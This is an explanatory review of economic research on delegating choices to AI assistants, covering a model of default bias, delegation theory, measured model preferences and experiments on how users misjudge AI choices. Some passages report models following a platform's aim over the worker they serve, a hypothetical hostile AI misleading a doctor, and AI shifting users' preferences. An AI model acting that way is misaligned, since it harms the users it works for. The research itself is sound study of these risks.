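# When users wrongly believe an AI shares their values: effects on welfare

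## Delegation, values and welfare: the basic model

People increasingly delegate decisions to AI assistants, meaning that they let the assistant make a decision on their behalf rather than just helping them decide. Someone asked to donate to a charity, for example, may tell an assistant to choose an amount and send it. Research can establish how good the charity is, but the right amount also depends on how generous the donor wants to be, so it differs from person to person. Personal preferences also matter when deciding how much risk to take with savings or how long to wait for a larger payment. People who delegate such choices rely on their expectations of what the AI will do, and experiments show that these expectations are often wrong. Economists have begun to work out how much worse off these errors leave people, starting from an older theory about managers and their better-informed subordinates.

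### Three ways to settle a gift

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) sets out a small model that fits the charity case. The decision problem is described by a number ω, which here is how much the merits of this particular charity raise or lower the gift that would suit the average user. A user's type, θ, measures how far their preferences are from the average user's. The ideal action, which is the choice a fully informed user would make by their own preferences, is ω + θ.

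The AI chooses ω + b for every user. This choice is the model default, which is what an AI model chooses when the user's instructions do not settle the matter. The model bias, b, is the gap between the default and the average user's ideal action, and it can differ from one problem to the next. He and colleagues mention skewed training data and faults in the training procedure as possible sources of the bias, but take no position. If an assistant knows something about its user and adjusts for it, θ stands for the part of the user's tastes it still misses.

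The user loses the square of the distance between the action taken and the ideal one. A gift 20 dollars off the mark is therefore four times as bad as one 10 dollars off, and giving too much hurts as much as giving too little. The donor knows their own θ and knows roughly how charities vary, but does not know ω for the charity in hand. That leaves three options:

- Act on habit, and give what would be right for a typical charity. The expected loss is σ², the variance of ω.
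- Study the problem, at an attention cost c (the time and effort it takes to understand the decision well enough to take it), and then give the ideal amount.
- Delegate, and lose the squared mismatch (b − θ)².

The average loss from delegating is E[b²] + θ² − 2θE[b], where E is the average over many problems. If the AI's upward biases on some problems offset its downward biases on others, so that E[b] = 0, the last term is zero. A user with correct beliefs then delegates exactly when E[b²] + θ² is smaller than both σ² and c.

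Suppose the average user's ideal gift is 50 dollars for a typical charity and varies across charities with a standard deviation of 20 dollars, so σ² is 400. The AI is off by 10 dollars, too high as often as too low, so E[b²] is 100. The donor is 6 dollars more generous than the average user. Reading the charity's accounts would be as bad for the donor as a loss of 200, which is the loss from a gift about 14 dollars away from the ideal.

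| Option | What happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | The donor gives 56 dollars every time | 400 |
| Study | The donor reads the accounts and gives the ideal amount | 200 |
| Delegate | The AI gives its default | 100 + 36 = 136 |

The donor delegates and is 64 better off than without the AI. If the accounts had been quicker to read (any c below 136), studying them would have been the better choice. A donor 20 dollars more generous than average would lose 500 by delegating but only 400 by following habit, so he should never delegate. The paper proves more generally that, among users with correct beliefs, welfare falls steadily as tastes move away from the average, because the default suits unusual people less. Access to the AI cannot hurt any of these users, because they can always choose not to use it.

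A consistent bias in the AI changes who gains from delegating. If the AI always gives 10 dollars too much, a donor who is 6 dollars more generous than average loses 16 by delegating, while one who is 6 dollars less generous loses 256. The difficulty of the problem also matters. He and colleagues allow for study that gives the donor only a noisy signal about the charity. If the noise has the same variance as ω, careful study still leaves an expected loss of 200, and the donor in the table should delegate even if study takes no effort.

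### Values and ability

In this model the AI assesses every charity perfectly, and the whole loss comes from its bias. A real assistant may also mistake a failing charity for a good one. If such errors average out to zero and are unrelated to the bias, they add their own variance to the loss. A gift of 75 dollars where the donor would have given 56 could come from either bias or error. Better data and better reasoning reduce the errors but don't change the gap between b and θ.

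Users can also be right about an AI's ability and wrong about its values, or the reverse. A donor may have an accurate view of how well an assistant reads accounts and still have no idea how generous it is. Most earlier research concerned beliefs about ability. He and colleagues cite Vafa and colleagues (2024), who asked people to predict how an agent would do on one task from its performance on another. People predicted well for humans and poorly for language models. Those tasks had factual answers, so a user could in principle check the AI's work and learn from it. A donor has no factual answer to check a gift against.

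We can speak of an AI's values without assuming that it wants anything. Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024) argue in *Generative AI as Economic Agents* that training leads an AI to act as though it were maximizing some implicit preferences, which may differ from the user's and which the user does not directly control. On this account, an AI can harm a user without malice. If a donor would have given 40 dollars and the AI gives 60, the donor spends the same extra 20 dollars whether the AI was scheming or merely defaulted to larger donations.

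### Why delegate to an agent with different values

Delegating to someone whose values match yours imperfectly is still worthwhile if the mismatch does less harm than the alternatives. Organizational economists had studied this trade-off for decades before AI assistants existed. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) restates Bengt Holmström's 1984 model, in which a manager must pick a number. The best number for the manager is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only a subordinate can see it. The subordinate would like the chosen number to be higher than that by b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen number and the one it prefers.

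When b = 0.2, a manager who decides alone picks 0.5 and loses 0.083 on average. Delegating gives an average loss of b², or 0.04, so it roughly halves the loss even though the subordinate always overshoots. Holmström's manager does better still by setting a ceiling of 0.8. The subordinate then picks their favorite number if it is below the ceiling and 0.8 otherwise, which reduces the average loss to about 0.029. A donor does something similar by telling the assistant to give what it thinks right, up to 70 dollars. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) treats a more general version of the problem and finds that free choice within an interval remains optimal when preferences are close enough.

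The manager could instead keep the decision and ask the subordinate for the number. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that a manager prefers to hand over control rather than ask, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the manager's uncertainty. A subordinate who wants higher numbers will exaggerate and the manager will discount the report, so information is lost. With b = 0.2, the most a subordinate can credibly convey in the standard model is whether the right number is above or below 0.1. The manager's loss is then about 0.061, which is worse than the 0.04 from letting the subordinate decide.

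Dessein's argument assumes that the manager knows the subordinate's bias, a condition that matters a good deal for AI. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, point out that when the divergence depends on facts only the subordinate can see, asking the subordinate for advice may be better or worse than delegating. In their laboratory experiment, managers who delegated set tighter limits as interests diverged, as theory predicts. But managers' choice between delegating and asking followed no steady pattern, and many kept the decision for themselves. Keeping it was defensible, since workers almost always told the truth when interests coincided and distorted it mainly when interests clashed. It is unclear whether AI advice would be as informative. Immorlica and colleagues note that an AI rated on how helpful it seems during a conversation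 may overstress striking features of an option without stating anything false.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption of a known bias. The user is uncertain about the AI's values and competence, and weighs its value alignment, accuracy (how good its beliefs are) and reach (which decisions it can access).

One of their examples shows a tradeoff between alignment and accuracy. Alice may open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal chance. On her own she would always open it, for an average of 2. Bob can learn one value that is not in the box before deciding, but his payoff from opening it is either 4 higher or 3 lower than hers, with equal chance, and he decides by his own payoff. If Bob shared Alice's values, delegating would bring her 2.33 on average, so his information would be worth 0.33. The difference in values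 lowers her average by 0.42, to 1.92, so she should open the box herself. If Bob's payoffs differed from hers by only half a point either way, he would make the same choices as a perfectly aligned Bob, and Alice should delegate. In a yes-or-no decision, a difference in values affects Alice's welfare only if it changes Bob's choice, whereas in the charity model every dollar of mismatch matters.

It would still be a mistake to trust the half-point Bob with every decision, because he will sometimes open a box that is certain to hold −0.2. This is the idea behind Herrmann and colleagues' main theorem on universal delegation, which means being willing to hand over any decision. A rich enough set of problems will include one on which the two parties disagree. Universal delegation is therefore rational only if the user, on learning what the AI believes and wants, would come to share its ranking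 of the available acts. Even with identical values, the user would have to defer completely to the AI's expectations. For delegation in a particular context, the AI only has to do better than the user on average over the problems likely to come up there.

Greater reach alone can make delegation worthwhile. In another example, Bob has the same beliefs and values as Alice but can open two good boxes that she cannot, and the average payoff per box rises from 0.67 to 1.9. An assistant that can compare thousands of charities has a similar advantage over a donor who knows four. Greater reach can also expose the user to worse problems than they would have faced alone.

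Competence does not always make up for doubtful values, though. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, study a doctor who must decide what patient data to show an AI that may be either helpful or hostile. Suppose 40% of patients need a risky treatment, and the doctor scores +1 for each patient rightly treated and −1 for each wrongly treated. Without the AI, the doctor treats nobody and scores zero. If the doctor shows the AI an attribute that splits the patients 40 to 60, a helpful AI may identify exactly those who need treatment, for an average score of 0.4 per patient. A hostile AI can lead the doctor to treat the other 60% instead, for an average of −0.6, with a report that is consistent with everything the doctor already knows. Showing the AI more data therefore improves the best case but also worsens the worst case. A hostile AI is an extreme assumption, and a model with a fixed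 bias toward generosity is a much milder problem, but the example shows why accuracy and alignment cannot simply be added together.

### Judging the outcome

The donor in these examples chose to delegate, so it isn't obvious how to evaluate the result. Bernheim and Taubinsky describe the standard economic approach as assuming that people always choose what is best for them. On that assumption, choosing to delegate would itself prove that delegation served the user. But the choice doesn't prove this when the user was wrong about what the AI would do.

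Outcomes should be judged here by the user's true preferences and the AI's actual behavior. A donor who expects to lose 50 but loses 500 has lost 500, even if they never find out. Expectations affect welfare only through the choices they lead to. Economists apply the same standard to other mistaken beliefs. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) defines "objective" welfare as an average over how the world really behaves, and proves that by this measure a person who learns with a wrong model never does better than one with the right model. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026), on taxation when AI agents make choices for people, applies the user's true utility to what the agent actually carried out. The standard doesn't correct the user's tastes, so if a donor is stingy, the ideal gift is the small one that donor prefers.

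The model counts the user's loss but not the charity's gain, and it treats errors in both directions as equally bad. It also assumes that people care about the result and the effort but not about who decides, which is doubtful. In the experiments of *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants declined AI help more often when it meant delegating an action than when it meant getting advice on the same task. They may have feared mistakes or disliked giving up control. If they disliked giving up control, delegation also lowers their welfare in a way that the squared mismatch leaves out.

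The largest assumption is that the donor has a true preference to compare the delegated gift with. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim (2016) thinks it likely that people combine the many aspects of their experience into one judgment only when something calls for it, such as having to choose. A donor who delegates may therefore never have formed a view on this charity. The delegated gift can still be judged, but less precisely. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* describes Bernheim and Rangel's approach, which defines welfare directly in terms of choice. Applied to the donor, it suggests replacing the single ideal gift with the range of gifts they would make on different occasions when properly informed. If that range runs from 50 to 60 dollars, nobody can call a delegated gift of 58 dollars a mistake, but one of 90 dollars still is.

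Preferences that the AI itself changes are harder to deal with. The donor who is 6 dollars less generous than average, and whose assistant always gives 10 dollars more than the average user would, has a loss of 256 on each gift. After a year the donor may have come to like giving at that level, in which case the loss is zero by their new preferences but still 256 per gift by their old ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that using either set of preferences as an AI system's goal causes problems. Scoring by current preferences rewards the AI for making people easier to please, while scoring by the original ones can lock people into views they would have outgrown. The paper compares eight such rules and finds problems with all of them. Some reward unwanted influence, and others are so cautious that in many settings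 they only allow the AI to do nothing.

Little is known about how much AI systems shift tastes of this sort. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences even when it is not* (2026) reports experiments in which people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. This change in whom people want to talk to may not carry over to generosity or patience.

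The problem hardly arises for a single gift, because the donor's preferences on the day of delegation predate anything the AI does with the money. For an assistant that handles someone's giving for years, the best available substitute for those preferences is probably the path the person's preferences would have taken under some reference policy, such as minimal intervention. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes this kind of baseline for limiting an AI's influence. Nobody observes that path, and choosing the reference policy involves a view about which influences are welcome.

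## What AI models choose when instructions leave room

The charity example assumed a bias of 10 dollars. Researchers can measure the biases of real models much as they measure people's tastes, by offering a model a choice between a safe payment and a gamble, or giving it money to divide, and recording what it picks. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that models have defaults, that these differ between models, and that some are far from what people typically choose. A model's choice can also vary a lot with the setting of the task, so b is rarely one fixed number.

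### Where defaults come from

Developers first train a model on a vast amount of human writing, then adjust it using people's judgments of its answers. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) point out that developers instil some tendencies deliberately, such as caution and politeness, while others come from the training text unintentionally. People like answers that sound fair and agreeable, so their judgments may, as a side effect, teach a model to split money evenly. People also like to get a complete answer straight away, and Cook and colleagues suspect that this makes models impatient in economic choices.

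Some choices may reflect remembered results rather than preferences. Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, justified offering another player 40% of a sum by citing game theory, where people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50%. The reason for such an offer doesn't matter to a user, because the model gives away the same amount in either case.

Developers also write rules for how a model should behave, and a company that deploys the model can add a system prompt, text the model receives before the user's first message. In the Federal Reserve experiments, Google's Gemma 3 responded more to a description of a person in the system prompt than to one in the user's message. Users have little say in any of this. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) describes the values in these systems as inherited from training and corporate design decisions.

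Instructions could in principle override a default, but the user would have to foresee every trade-off. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, argue that nobody can state their preferences in advance for every unforeseen decision an agent will face. A donor who asks for a "generous but sensible" gift rules out 1 dollar and 10,000 dollars but leaves most of the range in between to the default. Developers could set that default on purpose. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model (trained it further toward a chosen objective), and its choices then closely matched preset levels of risk aversion. A developer would still have to decide whose risk aversion to aim for.

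### Risk

The broadest measurements come from *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026), which compared 547 people with 54 models released by six developers between January 2025 and July 2026. The models filled in questionnaires about risk-taking, chose between lotteries and sure payments, and answered dilemmas that people had written about their own lives, such as whether to pay for training in a new career. Only 29 models were competent and consistent enough to keep in the main analysis. As a group, they were slightly more risk averse than the people, and they varied less. Someone with an unusual attitude to risk may therefore have trouble finding a model that shares it.

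The models still differ enough to change outcomes. Offered either a sure 30,000 dollars or a 1% chance of 10 million dollars, worth 100,000 dollars on average, Grok 4.20 took the gamble, while Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the sure payment. Neither choice is a mistake, so it matters whose attitude to risk guides the decision.

A model's attitude to risk also varies with the kind of risk. Claude Opus 5 was fairly willing to go whitewater rafting in the questionnaire but cautious with money. Across models, questionnaire scores predicted how risky the advice on personal dilemmas would be, but lottery choices did not. When the prize was 10 dollars, many models worked out which option paid more on average. Clear differences appeared only with stakes of 1,000 dollars or more, so a user who watched an assistant handle small bets would learn little about what it would do with their savings.

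Fish and colleagues repeated the main tests with two other wordings and varied how much the models reasoned. The link between questionnaire scores and advice held under each wording, although for written advice it weakened at the lowest reasoning level. More capable models chose more consistently, so these defaults should become easier to measure as models improve.

Buchanan and Foster measured risk aversion in twelve models by having each choose between portfolios. They fitted a formula in which a portfolio's value is its expected return minus β times the sum of the squared return and the squared standard deviation. Every model was risk averse, and β ranged from 0.0031 to 0.0114. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 35%. By the fitted formula, OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose choices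 He and colleagues compared with people's predictions in 2025, picks the safer portfolio, and the smaller GPT-4o mini picks the riskier one. A user who switched from GPT-4o to GPT-4o mini to save money would also change their investment policy.

These twelve models answered with a single letter and no reasoning, and none is among the strongest models of late 2026. They never preferred a portfolio that was worse on both return and risk. But adding a third, clearly worse portfolio changed how strongly they favored one of the original two, and most strongly favored one label when the two portfolios were identical. These effects change which portfolio a model chooses mainly when two options are close in value.

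### Generosity and fairness

Cook and colleagues studied ten models whose weights anyone can download. In their main task, player A offers player B a share of a pot and keeps the rest. If B refuses, A keeps everything, so a purely selfish A offers nothing. Most of the models offered close to half when playing A, while Gemma 3 consistently offered nothing.

To compare the models with people, the researchers fitted a standard formula for dislike of inequality. If A offers B a share p of up to half the money, A's payoff is (1 − p) − α(1 − 2p), where α measures how much A dislikes having more than B. Each extra dollar offered costs A one dollar and narrows the gap by two, so A prefers an even split if α is above 0.5 and giving nothing if it is below. In human experiments, dislike of inequality is about 0.4 to 0.5 on this scale. For eight of the nine models with usable estimates, α was between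 roughly 1.5 and 3.7.

The even split depended, however, on the model's role and on how the game was described. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended offering about 1% of the pot when it advised player A, but offered about 44% when it played as player A itself. Llama 4 Scout showed a similar jump, and its offers fell to zero when Cook and colleagues presented the game as a currency trade. A user who asks an assistant for advice, likes the answer and then hands over the decision may therefore get a very different choice. It also isn't clear which role better represents an assistant giving away a donor's money. The adviser role is arguably closer, and in that role several of these models recommended offering far less than most people would expect from the headline result. Such swings add to the user's loss even when they average out, because the loss depends on E[b²].

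The same defaults also affect how models bargain. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a split and both get nothing if the other refuses, so a willingness to refuse protects a player against poor offers. *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) found that models showed more "guilt" than people, meaning they were more inclined to avoid an unfair advantage, and less "envy", meaning they rejected fewer low offers. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern for a Gemma model, which accepted practically any positive offer. An assistant like this would readily share its user's money and accept bad terms on the user's behalf.

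That prediction may not carry over to longer interactions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested three open-weight models on fifteen simple choice tasks and then on three games of up to five rounds with a partner who followed a known rule. One was a public goods game, in which each token contributed returns less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the pair. The models weighed the other party's payoff about as much as their own in the simple tasks, but the estimated weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero in all three games. Concern for the environment was also lower in the games. Generosity on a standard test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in a negotiation, where its user may welcome some selfishness.

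### Patience and politics

There is less evidence on patience. Cook and colleagues had models play an unemployed worker who collects a benefit and receives one job offer a day. The worker must choose between taking the offered wage permanently and waiting for a better one. The lowest wage a model accepts implies a discount factor, which here is the value today of a dollar received tomorrow. The average discount factors ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8. Even at 0.8, a dollar received in ten days is worth only 11 cents today, far below standard estimates for people.

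These figures are weak evidence that the models prefer quick money. The researchers had told the models to maximize lifetime income, so a low factor may reflect bad calculation. Estimates also varied widely for the same model and wording, and Mistral Small 3.1's factor rose by 0.46 when the story changed from selling a financial asset to looking for work. A user would still lose from hasty decisions, whatever caused them.

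An assistant's moral and political defaults matter when a donor lets it pick the cause as well as the amount. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found systematic, repeatable leanings in the political opinions, cultural viewpoints and moral framings of widely used models. They warn that people who treat a model's output as neutral information may let its values shape their decisions without noticing. The models in those studies are now several generations old, so the findings are a poor guide to the direction or size of current models' leanings.

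### When the model also serves someone else

An assistant may receive instructions that conflict with its user's interests, for instance from the company that runs it. *Welfare-Opaque Income* includes a laboratory test of this, with 4,500 runs on five models. In each run the model chose a worker's weekly hours from 27 options between 5 and 70. Every option came with its after-tax income, any shortfall below a basic need, a fatigue figure, and a score that combined all three.

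When the prompt made the model a personal assistant with the task of maximizing the score, it picked the best option in all 450 runs. A further 450 runs, which simply asked for the highest score, gave the same result with one exception. In the remaining 3,600 runs the prompt added the aim of a platform that wanted more work completed, without saying how much weight this aim should get. The scores stayed on display. Each model had 720 of these runs:

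| Model | Runs above the best hours | Runs below | Runs at the best option | Average deviation (hours a week) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 9 | 0 | 711 | +0.03 |
| DeepSeek | 21 | 15 | 684 | −0.07 |
| GLM | 20 | 65 | 635 | −0.70 |
| GPT-mini | 196 | 11 | 513 | +1.54 |
| Qwen | 132 | 92 | 496 | +0.15 |

The platform's goal was more work, yet GLM mostly cut hours. GPT-mini and Qwen added hours mainly for the two lowest-paid worker profiles, while most of GLM's cuts fell on the best-paid one. Qwen's average looks harmless only because its errors in opposite directions cancel out. It chose something other than the best option in 31% of runs, and was typically off by 7 or 8 hours. Knowing that a provider has its own commercial aim is therefore not enough to predict which way a model will lean or which workers will be worse off.

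The faithful assistant's perfect record offers limited reassurance because the prompt displayed the answer. In a separate test, the models again named the best option in all 89 valid responses when they could see the scores. When they were given only the formula for the score, they found it in 26 of 90 responses, 18 of them from Claude. When they were given the incomes and fatigue figures without any formula, they matched the researchers' choice in 3 of 89.

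A model that failed when given the formula made a calculation error, but without the formula no choice was an error, because the task didn't specify how many dollars an hour of fatigue is worth. The models had to choose their own weights, as an assistant must when a user asks only for a good schedule.

### What personalization leaves over

An assistant that remembers past conversations and has seen ten years of someone's donations should not donate what the average person would. Such personalization is a serious objection to worrying about defaults. In the basic model, it shrinks θ, and the importance of defaults depends on how much of θ remains.

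Suppose ideal gifts vary across donors with a standard deviation of 20 dollars, a variance of 400. If an assistant can predict half of this variance, 200 remains, so its typical error is still about 14 dollars. To halve the typical error to 10 dollars, it would have to predict three quarters of the variance. Any bias that affects all users alike adds to this error, unless personalization corrects it too. Circumstances also add to the error. A donor who heard this morning that their job is at risk may want to give less, and no record of past gifts would show it.

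Differences between people can easily outweigh a model's bias. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, a 2026 working paper, asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of life stories. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. This is encouraging about bias, but another person's choice is a low bar. In the squared-loss model, the expected squared gap between two random people is twice the variance of tastes, while the gap between a model and a random person is the variance plus the model's squared bias, b². The model therefore predicts better whenever b² is smaller than the variance, even with no information about the individual. The comparison is only rough for either-or choices, but it shows how a model can match the average person well and still serve many users badly.

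A model may learn little about a user's tastes from what the user writes. Fish and colleagues had 254 people fill in the risk questionnaire and describe two dilemmas from their own lives, then collected 44,196 model responses. Each extra point on a model's own questionnaire score raised the chance that it recommended the riskier option by about 5 percentage points. An extra point on the participant's score raised it by about 3, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as that of the model's score. The models had no memory of the participants, so the study tested responses to a single message, not after long acquaintance.

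Giving models background facts about a person did not help much either. Cook and colleagues asked models to think like one of 60 fictional Americans, each with an age, occupation, home town and character sketch. The assigned person explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% for each of the six other models. In the job-search task, the assigned person explained little of the variation for any model. An assistant's memory probably holds many facts of this kind, though real records of past choices should be more informative.

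Stating priorities outright works better. Abels and colleagues wrote instructions for 24 different profiles, and the weights they inferred from the models' choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.83 to 0.92. The models followed extreme instructions well in most settings, though an instruction to care only about the environment produced a weight of 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another. They distinguished poorly between moderate instructions. Intended weights of one third and one half on money produced average weights of 0.47 and 0.48 in the games. A user who accurately describes moderate priorities could therefore still get choices that fit different ones.

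None of these experiments gave a model a real user's long record and compared its choices with the user's own. They show that some mismatch remains when a model is given short messages, character sketches or written priorities, but no one has measured how large it is for an assistant with years of data.

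## How far users overestimate the match: the experiments

In January 2025, He and colleagues asked 300 people in the United States to predict what an AI chatbot would choose on a user's behalf. As a group, participants wrongly expected it to choose much as people do, and individual participants expected it to lean toward whatever they had chosen themselves. The experiment is the most direct evidence on what people expect when the choice is a matter of taste.

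### Predicting GPT-4o's choices

The participants came from Prolific, an online platform for research studies. In the first part, they made nine choices of their own: two wagers, a decision about waiting for a later payment, four decisions about giving money to a stranger, and two games. Their choices affected their pay, and 100 tokens were worth 10 cents.

In the second part they read the instructions that the researchers had given the chatbot, which described it as a helpful assistant acting for a busy user. They then predicted its average choice in the same nine problems and in one new one. Each prediction within 10% of the truth earned 10 cents. The chatbot was GPT-4o, but participants did not know which model it was. The averages for six of the problems were:

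| Problem | People's own choice | People's prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given away, out of 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 |
| The same, when the stranger receives double | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 |
| Tokens wagered, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 |
| Tokens in 60 days that are as good as 150 in 30 days | 300.5 | 282.3 | 174.9 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
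| Number chosen in a guessing game | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the guessing game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins.

In the first problem, GPT-4o gave away nearly twice as much as people did. It was also far more patient, asking for about 25 extra tokens to wait another month, while people asked for about 150. People predicted little of either difference. Cook and colleagues found other models very impatient in their job-search task, so patience too seems to depend on the setting.

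He and colleagues measured how well people foresaw GPT-4o's choices by comparing the average prediction with what people and GPT-4o chose. In the first giving problem, the average prediction was 4.4 tokens above what people gave and 17.3 tokens below what GPT-4o gave. Their score, relative prediction accuracy, is the first distance divided by the sum of the two, which is 0.20 for this problem. A score of 0 means that people expect the AI to choose exactly as the average person does, and a score of 1 means that they predict its choice perfectly. The scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 across the nine problems and serve as estimates of r, the share of the model's bias that users foresee. A low r reflects a tendency to expect the AI to choose as people on average do, which He and colleagues call anthropomorphic projection.

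The score ignores direction, which makes the participants' predictions look better than they were. In the wager shown in the table, they predicted that the AI would risk more than people do, but it risked far less. The score is still 0.15, whereas a measure that included direction would give −0.22. Random error in the averages also pushes the score above zero, because distances cannot be negative. But the estimates are imprecise. In the problem where the stranger receives half a token for each token given, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.45, and even the upper limit would mean that people foresaw less than half of the bias.

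About 11% of participants copied text from the study's web page at least once, and some of them may have pasted the question into a chatbot. Excluding everyone who copied text lowers the scores slightly, to between 0.05 and 0.17.

### Generous people expect a generous AI

The averages hide large differences between participants. Everyone was predicting the same number for a chatbot that knew nothing about them, so their own tastes had no bearing on the right answer. Yet in the first giving problem, a participant who gave 10 tokens more than another predicted, on average, that the AI would give 3.5 tokens more. He and colleagues call this self-projection. They estimate its strength, ρ, as the slope of people's predictions on their own choices. A ρ of 0 means no self-projection, and a ρ of 1 means that differences in taste carry over completely into predictions.

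The slope was positive in all nine problems. It was lowest in the prisoner's dilemma, at 0.15, and highest in the giving problem where the stranger receives double, at 0.49. These figures are probably too low, because people answer such questions somewhat haphazardly, and this noise in their own choices flattens the slope. For the wagers and giving problems, the researchers could correct for this by using only the part of each choice that was predictable from the person's answers to similar problems. The corrected slopes run from 0.41 to 0.55.

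Both kinds of projection enter a single formula for what a person predicts:

prediction = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average person's choice + r × model bias

Based on the uncorrected estimates for the first giving problem, a participant who gives 50 tokens predicts that the AI will give about 40, and one who gives nothing predicts about 22. GPT-4o gave 49 for every participant. The prediction of the participant who gives 50 is closer only because GPT-4o happened to give a similar amount.

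When people guess the AI's choice, they put a good deal of weight on what they think other people would do, as well as on their own choice and the AI's true choice. If they simply guessed some point between their own choice and the AI's, the two estimates would add up to 1 in each problem. They add up to between 0.28 and 0.60, and the confidence intervals stay below 1 even with the corrected slopes.

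The tenth problem tests whether participants simply remembered their earlier answers and entered something similar. Participants predicted how much the AI would give away out of 200 tokens, a decision they had not faced themselves. Those who had given more out of 100 or 300 tokens still predicted a more generous AI. Measured as shares of the pot, the slopes were 0.42 and 0.44, similar to those for problems participants had seen. Choices in each of the four earlier giving problems explained between 10% and 18% of the variation in these predictions, while wagers explained 4% or less. People thus seem to project a particular trait, such as generosity, rather than a general habit of picking high or low numbers. The test cannot rule out that participants remembered the fraction they had given away, such as "about a quarter", and applied it again.

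In September 2025 the researchers ran the study again with 300 new participants, who predicted other people's choices instead of an AI's. They projected their own choices onto other people about as strongly as the earlier participants had onto the AI. The slope for AI was on average 0.87 times the slope for people, with ratios from 0.63 to 1.24 depending on the problem. But the new participants' average predictions were much more accurate. For example, they gave away 20 of 100 tokens on average and predicted that others would give 24. The two groups differed in age and generosity, so small differences between their results mean little. The main pattern makes sense, though, because people's errors toward their own tastes largely cancel out when a group predicts other people's choices. These errors also cancel when the group predicts the choices of an AI with its own bias, but the average prediction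 is still wrong.

People also seem to apply human standards to what an AI should do with someone's money. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom how socially appropriate it was to split £10 in each of eleven ways. Half judged splits made by a person, and the rest judged splits made by an AI model on a person's behalf. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer. The most common answers were the same in both cases, although the AI's offers were rated somewhat less appropriate overall. In a second experiment, people found it more appropriate to reject an offer from an AI than the same offer from a person. If a user lets an assistant bargain for them, the other side may therefore be more likely to reject its offers.

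Some people do expect AI to behave differently. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) studied guessing games like the one in the table, in which perfectly rational players who expect the same of each other all choose zero. It reports that players who chose zero against AI opponents did so because they expected the AI to choose zero too. Six of them cited the AI's ability to reason and four its tendency to cooperate. These players are very few, but they show that a group average near the human choice can include people with quite different ideas about AI.

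### When one's own choice is fair evidence

Using one's own choice to estimate what others would choose can be rational. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that a person's own answer is a sample of one, and that it makes sense to learn from it. Suppose someone has no idea what share of people prefer tea to coffee and considers every share equally likely. By the rules of probability, they should estimate that two thirds of people prefer tea if they prefer it themselves, and one third if they prefer coffee. Two people can therefore reach different estimates without either making a mistake in reasoning.

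Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement replied in 1994 that people rely on their own answers more than this argument justifies. In their experiments, people's estimates of how common an opinion was depended more on their own answer than on another person's, although the two are equally informative. The bias persisted even when people learned that 20 randomly chosen others had all given the same answer.

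By a rough calculation, Dawes's argument could justify this much projection onto AI only for someone very unsure how much the average person gives. Gifts out of 100 tokens had a standard deviation of about 26 tokens across participants. Suppose people treat the AI's choice as the human average plus some unknown bias, and that all the uncertainties follow bell curves. The corrected slope for this problem, 0.41, is then reasonable only for someone whose uncertainty about the average gift has a standard deviation of about 22 tokens. That person would find averages of 5 and 49 tokens both quite plausible, which is perhaps not absurd for someone who has never seen the results of such an experiment.

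Even a reasonable guess can lead to a bad decision if the person is too sure of it. A careful donor might guess that the AI leans their way but recognize that the guess could be far off. Because losses grow with the square of the mismatch, this doubt is a reason not to delegate. In the experiments by He and colleagues, people gave only their best guess, not how confident they were in it. The results therefore show that predictions lean toward people's own tastes, but not how far people underestimate the risk of a bad match.

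### What newer models would change

GPT-4o is an old model, and in this experiment it had to answer with a single number or letter, without reasoning first. Current assistants usually reason before they act, and they have different defaults.

The researchers also gave the problems to three other models of the period, and the answers varied widely. On the wager in the table, GPT-4o risked 12 tokens and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro risked all 100. The four models risked 41 on average, close to the 36.5 that people predicted. Participants did not know which model they were predicting, so a guess near the middle was sensible, and a low score on this problem is weak evidence of poor judgment.

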